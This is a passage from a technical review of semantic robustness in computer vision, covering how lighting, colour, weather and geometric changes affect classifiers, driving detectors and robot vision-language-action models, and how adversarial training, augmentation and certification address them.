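| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The paper's text gives slightly lower limits for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86. For contrast, people's answers begin to change at 0.28, but their accuracy doesn't drop until 0.77. This can happen if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

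None of the 13 classifiers in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the accuracy requirement allows no loss at all, and the ImageNet models missed it by about half a percentage point at most. On CIFAR-10, for which the team measured separate human limits, the largest gap was 8 points. The task is also easier than identifying the exact class, because a model that mistakes a sports car for a convertible still counts as having found a car. ResNet-50 lost only 0.4 points to brightness changes on this task, but up to 32 points in the earlier brightness test, where it had to choose among 1,000 classes and no human limit applied.

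The limits are based on average human performance, so a particular picture within them may still be unreadable. A real drop in human accuracy may also not be statistically significant, which would make the permitted range too wide.

Unlimited viewing time is more suitable for checking a label, because someone who needs two seconds to find the car can still confirm that it is there. A 200-millisecond glance is fairer for comparing people with a network that processes the picture once. Raters' colour vision and attention also affect the check. In one of Fazlija and colleagues' experiments, only 74 of 128 recruits provided usable ratings. Seventeen failed a colour vision test although all had reported normal colour vision, and some of them probably failed because they weren't paying attention.

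### Running the editor without a change

A diffusion editor can change details outside the requested edit. Yin and colleagues checked for this by regenerating pictures without an edit, but the studies that relit photographs with diffusion models lack this control.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for editing traces when testing VLMs. The researchers removed one object from each photograph and measured how much eight models' answer probabilities changed. As a control, they told the same editor to preserve the picture. Removing an object changed the probabilities more than this reconstruction did, so editing traces alone can't account for the full effect.

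The same study shows flaws that a no-change edit can't reveal. Three people judged 60 of the edited pairs without knowing how the models had answered. The right object was gone in 93.3% of their judgements, but the question still made sense in only 86.1%, even though these pairs had already passed automatic filters that rejected about 60% of the candidates. Human reviewers in *PROGRESSLM* (2026) rejected a larger share. They reviewed pictures that an editor had altered to contradict an instruction, checked both the contradiction and the realism, and kept only 23.5%.

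Whether an editor passes the no-change check also depends on the model under test. When *PRISM* (2025) reconstructed medical images without editing them, a classifier's scores hardly changed. But the reconstructions often garbled small text, which could mislead a VLM that had to read a label on the scan.

An editor may leave fewer traces when it has nothing to change. To remove a chair, for example, the editor has to generate the floor and wall behind it. A stricter control would be an edit of similar size that does not affect the answer, such as removing a cup when the question is about a bus. If the model fails after that edit too, the change to the bus is probably not the cause.

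### Rechecking the originals

A wrong original label can make a test record a correct answer as a failure. Suppose a photograph of a wolf is labeled "husky", and the model predicts "husky" because its training data contained the same mistake. If the model predicts "wolf" after the lighting changes, the test counts the correct prediction as an error.

Pictures with several correct labels cause a similar problem. Dimming a laptop might lead a model to answer "desk", which is also correct. Fazlija and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the picture has exactly one correct label and the model classified it correctly before the change. Without the second condition, which the ColorFool experiment lacked, an attacker could leave a misclassified photograph untouched and still claim success.

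To meet these conditions, Fazlija and colleagues selected their ImageNet photographs by hand. They used an earlier reassessment of the labels to find pictures that show a single ImageNet object, and rejected any that looked modified. This makes the errors easier to interpret but leaves out the cluttered scenes in which real systems often work.

### Sorting 40 errors

In a hypothetical test, a tester starts with 100 photographs that a model classifies correctly and whose labels people have confirmed. After an edit meant to change only the weather, the model misclassifies 40 of them. People who see only the edited pictures also misclassify 15 of those 40. Of the remaining 25, the model misclassifies 5 even when the editor receives no instruction to change the weather.

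$$40 - 15 - 5 = 20$$

The tester can attribute 20 errors to the intended change, half the number that the raw result suggests.

If people agree on a new label for 9 of the 15 pictures they missed, the edit probably changed the correct answer for those 9, and a model that gave the new label was right. If they can't agree on a label for the other 6, the edit probably removed the evidence.

For the 5 images that failed the no-change edit, the new weather might have caused an error even with a perfect editor, in which case 20 is too low. But 20 is too high if the full edit left more traces than the no-change edit did.

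To turn the count into an error rate, people must also label the 60 pictures that the model got right. Suppose they miss 5, perhaps because the object is barely visible and the model's answer was a lucky guess. That leaves 80 of the 100 pictures that people can label correctly. The model misses 25 of those 80 (about 31%), but only 20 of the errors (25% of the 80 pictures) can be attributed to the intended change. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval for that 25% is wide, from about 17% to 35%.

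## Does training on altered images remove the blind spots?

When a change to an image misleads a model, the obvious remedy is to add images with that change to the model's training. This worked fairly well against Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts, but they attacked the retrained network with the same kind of shift. Protecting a model against changes left out of its training is harder, and training on altered images can also teach a model to ignore information its task requires.

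### Average cases and worst cases

Data augmentation alters training pictures at random and keeps their labels. Let $w$ be the network's adjustable numbers, and let $\ell$ be a loss that is large when the network gives the labelled answer a low score. Training then solves

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \in S}\big[\ell(f_w(T(x;s)),\,y)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over labelled pictures $(x,y)$ and over random settings $s$ from a permitted set $S$. Adversarial training replaces the average over settings with the worst case:

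$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{s \in S}\; \ell(f_w(T(x;s)),\,y)\Big]$$

In each round, adversarial training searches for the settings that raise the loss most, then adjusts $w$ to lower the loss at those settings. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at 99 of 100 settings and 5 at the remaining one. The average is only about 0.15, so augmentation gives little weight to that one failure, whereas adversarial training tries to lower the 5 directly. However, adversarial training requires a new search for every picture in every round, and it doesn't correct failures that the search misses.

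Both formulas keep the label $y$ the same at every setting, so training can produce the excessive invariance described earlier if a change alters the correct answer.

### Protection against other kinds of change

Neither formula puts any weight on changes outside $S$, so training doesn't require a network to handle them, though it may still handle some if the features it has learned happen to help. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues tested ImageNet models on attacks not used in training and found that existing defences gave little protection. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) addresses the problem with a mathematical bound that depends on how much a network's internal features vary across the changes used in training.

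In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained copies of ResNet-50 against different attacks and tested each copy on all of them, using 100 of ImageNet's classes. One attack limits the largest change to any pixel, and another limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures. The other three alter the picture's JPEG encoding, shift pixels slightly out of place, or recolour the picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Its last column counts a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks.

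| Trained against | Unaltered | Largest change | Euclidean | JPEG | Shifted pixels | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Largest change | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Shifted pixels | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Recolouring | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
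| A random one of the five each time | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 |
| Perceptual distance | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

Training against recolouring gave almost no protection against other attacks, but training against either pixel-norm attack raised accuracy under recolouring from 2.4% to more than 30%. However, Dunn and colleagues found that pixel-based training made a network easier to fool with changes made in the early layers of an image generator.

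### Training within a perceptual distance

The last row of the table shows perceptual adversarial training, which searches for the worst picture $x'$ within a perceptual distance of the original:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_w(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

Here $d$ is a version of LPIPS without the learned weights. The network never trained on any of the five attacks, but it classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under every one of them, compared with 12.3% for the next best network.

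The five attacks were more familiar than that suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the five kinds of change differ greatly in size when measured by pixel norms but are similar in size when measured by LPIPS, so one perceptual limit can cover most of what the attacks do. Nearly all the pictures vulnerable to the Euclidean or pixel-shifting attack were also vulnerable to a perceptual one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the attacks exceeded the training limit by 13% or 76% on average, depending on which network was used to measure distance.

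Training relied on a fast, approximate search. A more thorough search, which measured perceptual distance with AlexNet, cut the network's accuracy from 72.6% to 2.4%. These changes were mostly subtle. When people saw the original and altered pictures for one second each, they called 27% of the pairs different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs.

The results for weather effects are more relevant to plausible changes. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much random corruptions raised each network's error rate, as a fraction of the rise for AlexNet. Across all corruptions, perceptual training lowered this fraction from 0.55 to 0.37. For weather effects alone, perceptual training raised it from 0.56 to 0.60, and the two kinds of pixel-based training raised it to 0.62 and 0.71. The perceptually trained network also misclassified 27.4% of unaltered pictures, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary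 network. The ordinary network was therefore probably more accurate in simulated bad weather.

Some evidence suggests that training on natural changes carries over to other natural changes better than adversarial training does. In *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021), networks trained on elastic distortions or on partly hidden objects did better on unseen changes than adversarially trained networks. On datasets with very similar classes, adversarial training gave no protection against elastic distortions or partly hidden objects.

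### Training on several semantic changes at once

Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks make fairly small changes. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) allows much larger ones and combines them. Its attack can shift the hue by any angle, multiply saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, change brightness by up to 0.2 in either direction, rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees, and add a small pixel attack.

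The order of the changes matters. If a pixel has a value of 0.5, adding 0.2 and then multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.49, but multiplying first gives 0.55. The attack therefore searches for a damaging order as well as damaging settings. Hsiung and colleagues started from a network already protected against pixel changes, then trained it on all six kinds of change. For ImageNet, they applied the changes in random order. These are the accuracies of three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

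| Trained against | Unaltered | Hue | Brightness | Rotation | Five semantic changes | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.1% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 62.4% | 38.1% | 53.6% | 51.0% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| All six changes | 60.0% | 51.0% | 57.7% | 56.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Under the five semantic changes, the pixel-trained network did worse than the unprotected one. Perceptual training also lowered accuracy under these changes. On CIFAR-10, a perceptually trained ResNet-50 classified 17.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 44.2% for an ordinary one. The broad protection that Laidlaw and colleagues found therefore didn't extend to changes of this size.

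The network trained on all six changes was nearly twice as accurate as the ordinary network when the attack combined the five semantic ones. But the ordinary network was about 12 points more accurate when the attack used brightness or rotation alone, and the two were level on hue. The trained network was less sensitive to these changes, with a brightness attack overturning only 3.9% of its correct answers, compared with 9.5% for the ordinary network. It scored lower on brightness and rotation because it classified fewer unaltered pictures correctly to begin with. Most of that deficit probably comes from the pixel training, since the pixel-trained network's accuracy on unaltered pictures had already fallen to 62.4%. Training on the semantic changes alone might give a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

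Another comparison suggests that random alteration can give about two-thirds of the improvement without any search over the semantic settings. Hsiung and colleagues started from a network that already had pixel protection and whose accuracy under the five semantic changes was 8.1%. Ordinary pixel-based adversarial training on a fixed set of randomly altered CIFAR-10 pictures raised that accuracy to 47.5%, while training with searched changes in random order reached 67.8%.

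All of these tests use kinds of change that the new network was trained on, so they don't show whether it can handle others, such as fog or a cast shadow. Treating every hue alike is also acceptable for an object classifier but not for a system that has to act on colour.

### Difficult objects for testing and training

In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2020) made difficult versions of objects to test YOLOv3, an object detector, then trained the detector on them.

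Their method removes an object from a photograph, fills the gap, and draws a new version in the same pose. A network divides the object into parts and describes the appearance of each part $k$ by a list of numbers, $V_k$. The new appearance is a weighted average of the lists from $n$ real objects of the same class:

$$V_k^{\text{new}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_k^j V_k^j, \qquad \alpha_k^j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_k^j = 1$$

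The search adjusts only the weights $\alpha$. It can combine the legs of one cow with the back of another, but it can't produce arbitrary pixel patterns. This restriction is meant to keep the object within its class.

The researchers scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which rises with correct boxes and falls with missed objects and false alarms. The detector scored 81.2 on photographs from COCO's training set. The score fell to 62.4 when the search changed the appearance of one object per picture, to 59.5 when it could also move the object, and to 46.5 when it changed and moved two objects. People accepted the labels of 93% of the edited objects and 99% of the real ones, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of the drop. The main comparison doesn't include objects redrawn without a search, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the redrawing.

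Shetty and colleagues trained the detector on a mix of edited and real pictures, adjusting only its last layers. The table shows scores on three sets of real photographs. The detector had not trained on two of them, Pascal VOC and UnRel. UnRel shows objects in unusual situations. AutoAugment is an existing method that alters whole pictures without targeting the detector's errors.

| Extra training data | COCO | Pascal VOC | UnRel |
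|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| Searched objects without the restriction | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| Searched objects, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
| One round of searched objects and AutoAugment | 47.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 |

Training on images from the unrestricted search lowered all three scores, which Shetty and colleagues attribute to unrealistic pictures. This supports the case for plausible training examples. With the restriction, four rounds of search and retraining raised the scores by one or two points, hardly more than AutoAugment did, though combining the two approaches worked best. Evidently, a search can find enough difficult examples to lower a score by 20 points or more, yet retraining on them may improve the detector only slightly on ordinary photographs. The main results also don't show how well the retrained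 detector would resist a new search.

### A robot arm under a spotlight

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) tested how VLAs respond to a spotlight and whether colour augmentation protects them. Most of their experiments use SmolVLA, a small VLA, on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

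The simulated spotlight has six settings: the hue, saturation and brightness of its colour, its intensity, its height and the width of its beam. The search scores each light by how far it pushes the arm off its usual path and whether the task fails. It tries 300 lights, 50 of them chosen at random, and favours settings similar to those that have already scored well. The highest-scoring light then stays the same for all 500 attempts in a set of tasks, whereas the random test uses a new light for each attempt.

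The researchers compared a model trained without augmentation with one trained on broadly altered images. They shifted the hue of these images by up to 180 degrees in either direction and multiplied saturation by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, with smaller changes to contrast and sharpness. The table shows success rates on three sets of LIBERO tasks.

| Tasks | Colour augmentation | Ordinary light | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight | Greyscale images |
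|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | None | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Broad | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| LIBERO-Object | None | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | Broad | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | None | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | Broad | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

Without augmentation, random spotlights caused most of the drop in performance, so the failures don't depend on a carefully chosen light. But the random lights could be any colour, including a saturated green that few kitchens or factories would use, so the result shows a broad weakness to coloured light, not the failure rate under ordinary lamps. An optimised light also cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a larger model, from 84.0% to 1.6% on LIBERO-Spatial.

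The simulator drew shadows and reflections in every test but in none of the training images. These effects can't explain the whole failure, because the model handled them under ordinary light. But a spotlight adds new shadows and reflections, and Watanabe and colleagues did not test their effect separately. Augmentation worked even though it changed the colour and brightness of whole images and added no shadows, which suggests that the new shadows and reflections were not the main problem.

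### What the greyscale test can show

Broad augmentation seemed to remove the model's blind spot for coloured light with almost no downside. To find out how, Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera images to greyscale, which removes hue and saturation but keeps shapes and differences in brightness. The augmented model did about as well as before on all three sets of tasks, while the other model almost always failed. The researchers conclude that augmentation had taught the model to discard colour.

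The greyscale test alone shows only that the augmented model could do these tasks without colour, not that it ignored colour when it was available. The augmentation could also multiply saturation by zero, which turns an image grey, so training had included grey or nearly grey images. For the other model, greyscale was another unfamiliar change, so its failures may have had little to do with telling objects apart.

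LIBERO's tasks rarely require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour, so they could not settle the question. Answering it required a task in which the correct action depends on colour.

### Red ball or blue ball?

Watanabe and colleagues had a real robot arm put a single red ball into a bin and, in a second task, pick either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. They also trained a third version of the model with the same augmentation but without changing the hue. They call this method ChromaGuard and write it as a min-max problem, but in practice they draw the settings at random, which makes it data augmentation.

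The table shows success rates in per cent for SmolVLA and a second VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$. Each single-ball figure comes from 40 trials and each two-ball figure from 80. The last column gives the number of times the robot grasped the wrong ball in the 80 trials under ordinary light, which I calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Colour augmentation | One ball, ordinary light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, ordinary light | Two balls, spotlight | Wrong ball |
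|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | None | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 21.3 | 2 |
| SmolVLA | Broad | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 | 37 |
| SmolVLA | Broad, hue fixed | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | None | 77.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 | 18.8 | 35 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Broad | 77.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 38 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Broad, hue fixed | 80.0 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 55.0 | 39 |

With broad augmentation, SmolVLA succeeded with the right ball 39 times under ordinary light and grasped the wrong one 37 times, about as expected from choosing at random. This is much stronger evidence that the model had stopped using colour than the greyscale test provided. The single-ball task doesn't reveal the problem, because both kinds of augmentation led to 67.5% success under the spotlight.

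The cause is that the augmentation changes the image but not the instruction. Suppose a demonstration shows the arm picking up a red ball rather than a blue one, and the augmentation rotates every hue by a third of the colour wheel. The red ball becomes green and the blue one becomes red, but the instruction is still to pick up the red ball, and the arm still reaches for the ball that is now green. Over many such examples, a ball's colour no longer indicates whether the instruction refers to it. The angle between the two hues stays the same, so a model could in principle still infer which ball had been red, but SmolVLA evidently didn't learn to do so.

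Keeping the hue fixed avoided this and raised success in ordinary light from 78.8% without augmentation to 95.0%. Better colour recognition can't explain much of that gain, since the model without augmentation had grasped the wrong ball only twice. Varying brightness and saturation may have made the augmented model more tolerant of small changes in the camera image. With 80 trials, the 95% margins of error are about 10 points for the lower figure and 7 for the higher one. These margins cover chance variation between trials, but not differences that retraining the models might produce.

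For $\pi_{0.5}$, keeping the hue fixed raised success in ordinary light by less than 4 points, or three trials out of 80. Even without augmentation, this model had grasped the wrong ball almost as often as it succeeded, so it had little ability to tell the colours apart. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its original training was the cause. Its results neither confirm nor contradict the finding that broad augmentation destroys colour discrimination, so only the SmolVLA results support that finding.

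A harder test with SmolVLA used red and pink objects, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness. Hue-fixed augmentation alters both, so it could have caused the same kind of damage. But the model trained with it succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials under ordinary light, compared with 65.0% without augmentation and 50.0% with broad augmentation. Under the spotlight it succeeded in 72.5%, and in all 11 failures it grasped the object of the wrong colour.

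## How should robustness be measured in view of these failures?

A robustness score reflects only the tasks and image changes in the test. For example, the harm that broad colour augmentation did to SmolVLA became apparent only when Watanabe and colleagues tested the model on a task that depended on colour. The usual tests of image classifiers use ordinary photographs and small pixel changes.

A model in use will encounter new light, weather, viewpoints and materials. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs and its score against small pixel changes don't measure how well it performs under these conditions. Evaluators should therefore test semantic changes directly, either by making them and measuring the result or by collecting difficult scenes, as RoboStressBench does.

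Several earlier results support the second step. GoogleNet overtook VGG19 in strong light, Inception-v3 had the lowest ImageNet error but the smallest robust range of viewpoints, and pixel-based training made ResNet-50 less accurate under five combined semantic changes. But the conclusion also depends on the premise that performance on artificially altered pictures predicts performance in the real world.

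### What real attackers can do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what limits the attackers of real systems face. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. A spammer can compose an image from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. None of these attackers needs a picture that people can't tell from an original. The team looked for a real system where an attacker would need one and found no convincing case.

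Research papers often justified pixel-norm limits with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it would be easier to knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing one however accurate its classifier is.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network misclassifies one. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiment, the undefended ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs and the pixel-trained one misclassified 37.6%. An attacker would need about four photographs on average to get an error from the first network, and fewer than three from the second.

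Whether a defence is worthwhile therefore depends on how often attacks occur. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the ordinary and the defended model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ their accuracy under attack. If every error costs the same, the defended model makes fewer errors when the share of attacked pictures exceeds

$$q = \frac{c_0 - c_1}{(c_0 - c_1) + (a_1 - a_0)}$$

Hsiung and colleagues' network trained on all six changes lost 16.1 points of accuracy on unaltered photographs and gained 18.3 under the five semantic changes. It is therefore the better choice only if at least 47% ($16.1/34.4$) of its pictures have undergone such an attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds that an error an attacker can find easily and repeat at will may matter more than many scattered ones.

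Gilmer and colleagues tried a crude attack on the best MNIST defence of the time, which had withstood every attempt to fool it with pixel changes of up to 0.3. Its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background around each digit. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, typically within six tries.

One recommendation is to choose several families of changes that preserve a picture's content, leave some of them out of training, and test the network on those. This would avoid a weakness of many training studies, which test a network on the same kinds of change it was trained on. But this test wouldn't show whether the chosen families resemble the changes that occur without an attacker.

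### Do altered pictures predict results on real ones?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) provide the main evidence against the missing premise in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models on artificially altered pictures and on natural shifts, sets of unaltered photographs that differ in some way from the original test set. One of these, ImageNetV2, is a new collection intended to reproduce the ImageNet test set.

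More accurate models tend to do better on any test, so the team first removed that effect. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new photographs, and another's from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher, although it has lost far more. The researchers fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 models that had no special robustness training. It gives the accuracy to expect on the new photographs from a model's accuracy on the old ones. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected accuracy:

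$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

Models that were unusually robust to artificial noise, blur and weather were only slightly more likely to be unusually robust on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so one kind of robustness accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. For attacks that make small changes to pixels, the correlation was −0.05.

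The same experiment also weakens the second step of the argument. Among the 78 ordinary models, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. It also explained 95% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. All the models did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but their ranking hardly changed.

This is a serious objection to treating a high score on artificial changes as proof of general robustness, but a weaker one to semantic tests with a narrower purpose. ImageNetV2 involves no particular change of light or viewpoint, so it can't show whether a lighting test predicts failures under real lighting. Even the best of the accurate models beat the curve on ImageNetV2 by only about two points, so there was also little for any test to predict. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions,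 where the models differed more, training on artificial image changes gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

Taori and colleagues acknowledge that their averages could hide useful individual tests. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur was more closely related to robustness on new photographs than most other measures were, but training a model on brightness changes or blur gave it no substantial advantage on those photographs.

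Effective robustness can mislead when reported alone. On video frames that look alike to people, networks trained against pixel attacks scored 6.7 points above the curve on average. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without that training, because the training had reduced their ordinary accuracy by more than it reduced the drop.

The experiment predates CLIP, and its artificial tests included no search for misleading lights or poses. To test the premise directly, evaluators could rank current models by their accuracy on relit pictures, rank them again on photographs of similar objects under real lamps, and compare the two rankings. Without such a comparison, a score for one semantic change is good evidence only about that change. Evaluators also cannot solve the problem by testing every change. *Robustness and invariance properties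 of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem, which is why researchers use standard lists instead.

### Random draws, searches and certificates

After choosing a change, an evaluator has to decide how to explore its settings. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the settings for a particular picture. The chance that $n$ random draws all miss the failures is

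$$(1 - 0.01)^n$$

If a model fails on 1% of the plausible variations of a picture, a test of 100 independent random draws will find no failure 37% of the time. It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even 100 draws without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 3%.

An optimised search can find such a rare failure in far fewer tries, but a search alone would not have shown that random spotlights already caused most of SmolVLA's failures. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no setting within stated bounds changes the model's answer. It can rule out failures, which neither random draws nor a search can do when the settings vary continuously. But the guarantee covers only the kind of image change considered in the proof, and the unchanged answer may be wrong, as it was for the certified MNIST network.

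### A search for the worst case in driving

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, searched for the image changes that most harm bird's-eye-view detectors, which are used in self-driving research. These detectors combine pictures from several cameras around a car and mark each vehicle or pedestrian on a map seen from above. The possible changes were shifting the colours, adding motion blur, or enlarging and moving the pictures by up to 10%, with separate settings for each camera.

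The usual score for such detectors, mean average precision, is a poor guide for an optimiser. An object counts as found if the predicted position lies within a threshold distance $\tau$ of the true one, so the score stays flat until a prediction crosses the threshold and then jumps. The researchers instead maximised

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v} \min(d_v, \tau)$$

where $d_v$ is the distance from true object $v$ to the nearest prediction of the same class. With a threshold of 2 metres, pushing a prediction from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away leaves the usual score alone but raises this one, which tells the optimiser that it is making progress.

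The search treats the permitted settings as a box, tests its centre, and cuts it into thirds. It then divides the most promising pieces again, favouring those where the loss changes steeply. This works well if small changes in the settings cause small changes in the loss. The team assumes this for colour shifts without proving it, and a detector can also abruptly stop detecting an object. The harm caused by the worst settings found in 2,500 tries is a lower limit on the possible harm.

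On five test frames, the search found only slightly more damaging colour shifts than random draws did, but clearly more damaging geometric changes. One detector, a version of PETR, found 38.4 objects per frame in the unaltered pictures. The worst of up to 2,000 random colour shifts reduced this to 24.4, and the search reduced it to 23.2. When the pictures were enlarged and moved instead, the worst random draw reduced it to 19.6 and the search to 14.4. Keeping the worst of up to 2,000 draws is itself a crude search, so the random figures don't estimate how detectors would do on average.

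The table shows mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, for four of the ten detectors in the main benchmark, which used a small subset of the validation data.

| Detector | Unaltered | Colour | Enlarged and moved | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolarFormer (ResNet-101) | 36.7 | 28.2 | 14.9 | 22.9 |
| ORA3D | 35.9 | 27.6 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| PETR (largest version) | 38.0 | 18.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
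| BEVDet | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first three detectors are about equally accurate on unaltered pictures, but a colour shift lowers PETR's score by more than half and the others' by less than a quarter. This is newer evidence that accuracy on unaltered pictures can be a poor guide to performance under a specific change, even if it predicts how models rank on a new collection of photographs.

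BEVDet's results of exactly zero under three unrelated changes are harder to accept. Wang and colleagues suggest that its data augmentation may have made it fragile, but earlier work found the same detector fairly resistant to random corruptions. The zeros could also come from a fault in how the altered images reached the detector. Running BEVDet through the same process with every change set to zero would help check this.

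Another problem with the geometric test is that its failures aren't clear cases of over-sensitivity. A detector judges distance partly from apparent size, using the known properties of the camera. If software enlarges the picture by 10% without updating the camera data, a car 30 metres away appears to be at about $30/1.1 = 27.3$ metres. A person working from the same picture and camera data would make the same mistake. The test therefore measures tolerance of a wrongly calibrated camera, which is a reasonable thing to test.

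A larger experiment, on 6,019 frames, reused each set of settings for about 20 frames in a row, which is closer to a lasting camera fault than a new colour shift for every frame. Under the reused colour settings, the precision of a small detector, BEVFormer, fell from 13.2 to 0.7. Under the worst of five random draws on each frame, it fell only to 12.2. Reused settings ought to do less harm than settings tuned to each frame, but in the main benchmark the tuned settings lowered the same detector's precision only from 18.9 to 10.8. Something besides the frames and the reuse of settings must have differed between the two experiments, so the near-total failure needs confirming.

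### Proving that a change does no harm

In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) certify classifiers against brightness, contrast, blur, rotation and other semantic changes. They certify a smoothed classifier built from the original network, not the network itself. The smoothed classifier applies the change to a picture at many random settings and chooses the class with the highest average probability.

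For a brightness shift, the proof depends on the fact that brightening a picture by $\alpha$ and then by a random amount $\epsilon$ is the same as brightening it once by $\alpha + \epsilon$. If an attacker adds $\alpha$, the smoothed classifier therefore averages over almost the same collection of pictures as before, with the random amounts all shifted by $\alpha$. A small shift can't change the average much. When the random amounts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer is certain to stay the same if

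$$|\alpha| < \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower limit on the average probability of the top class, $p_B$ is an upper limit on the average probability of every other class, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.3$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the guarantee covers every shift smaller than about 0.38. This range easily includes the slightly brighter photograph from the start of the report, which had a shift of 0.1 but was far outside the usual pixel-norm limits.

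Rotation is harder because each turn blends neighbouring pixels, so two turns of 15 degrees don't give quite the same picture as one turn of 30. The method therefore tests many closely spaced angles, computes how far any picture in between can differ from the nearest tested one, and certifies the network against pixel changes of that size. Although a pixel norm describes large rotations poorly, it works well for the small differences between these pictures.

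These are the results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns show accuracy under the strongest attacks that the team tried.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
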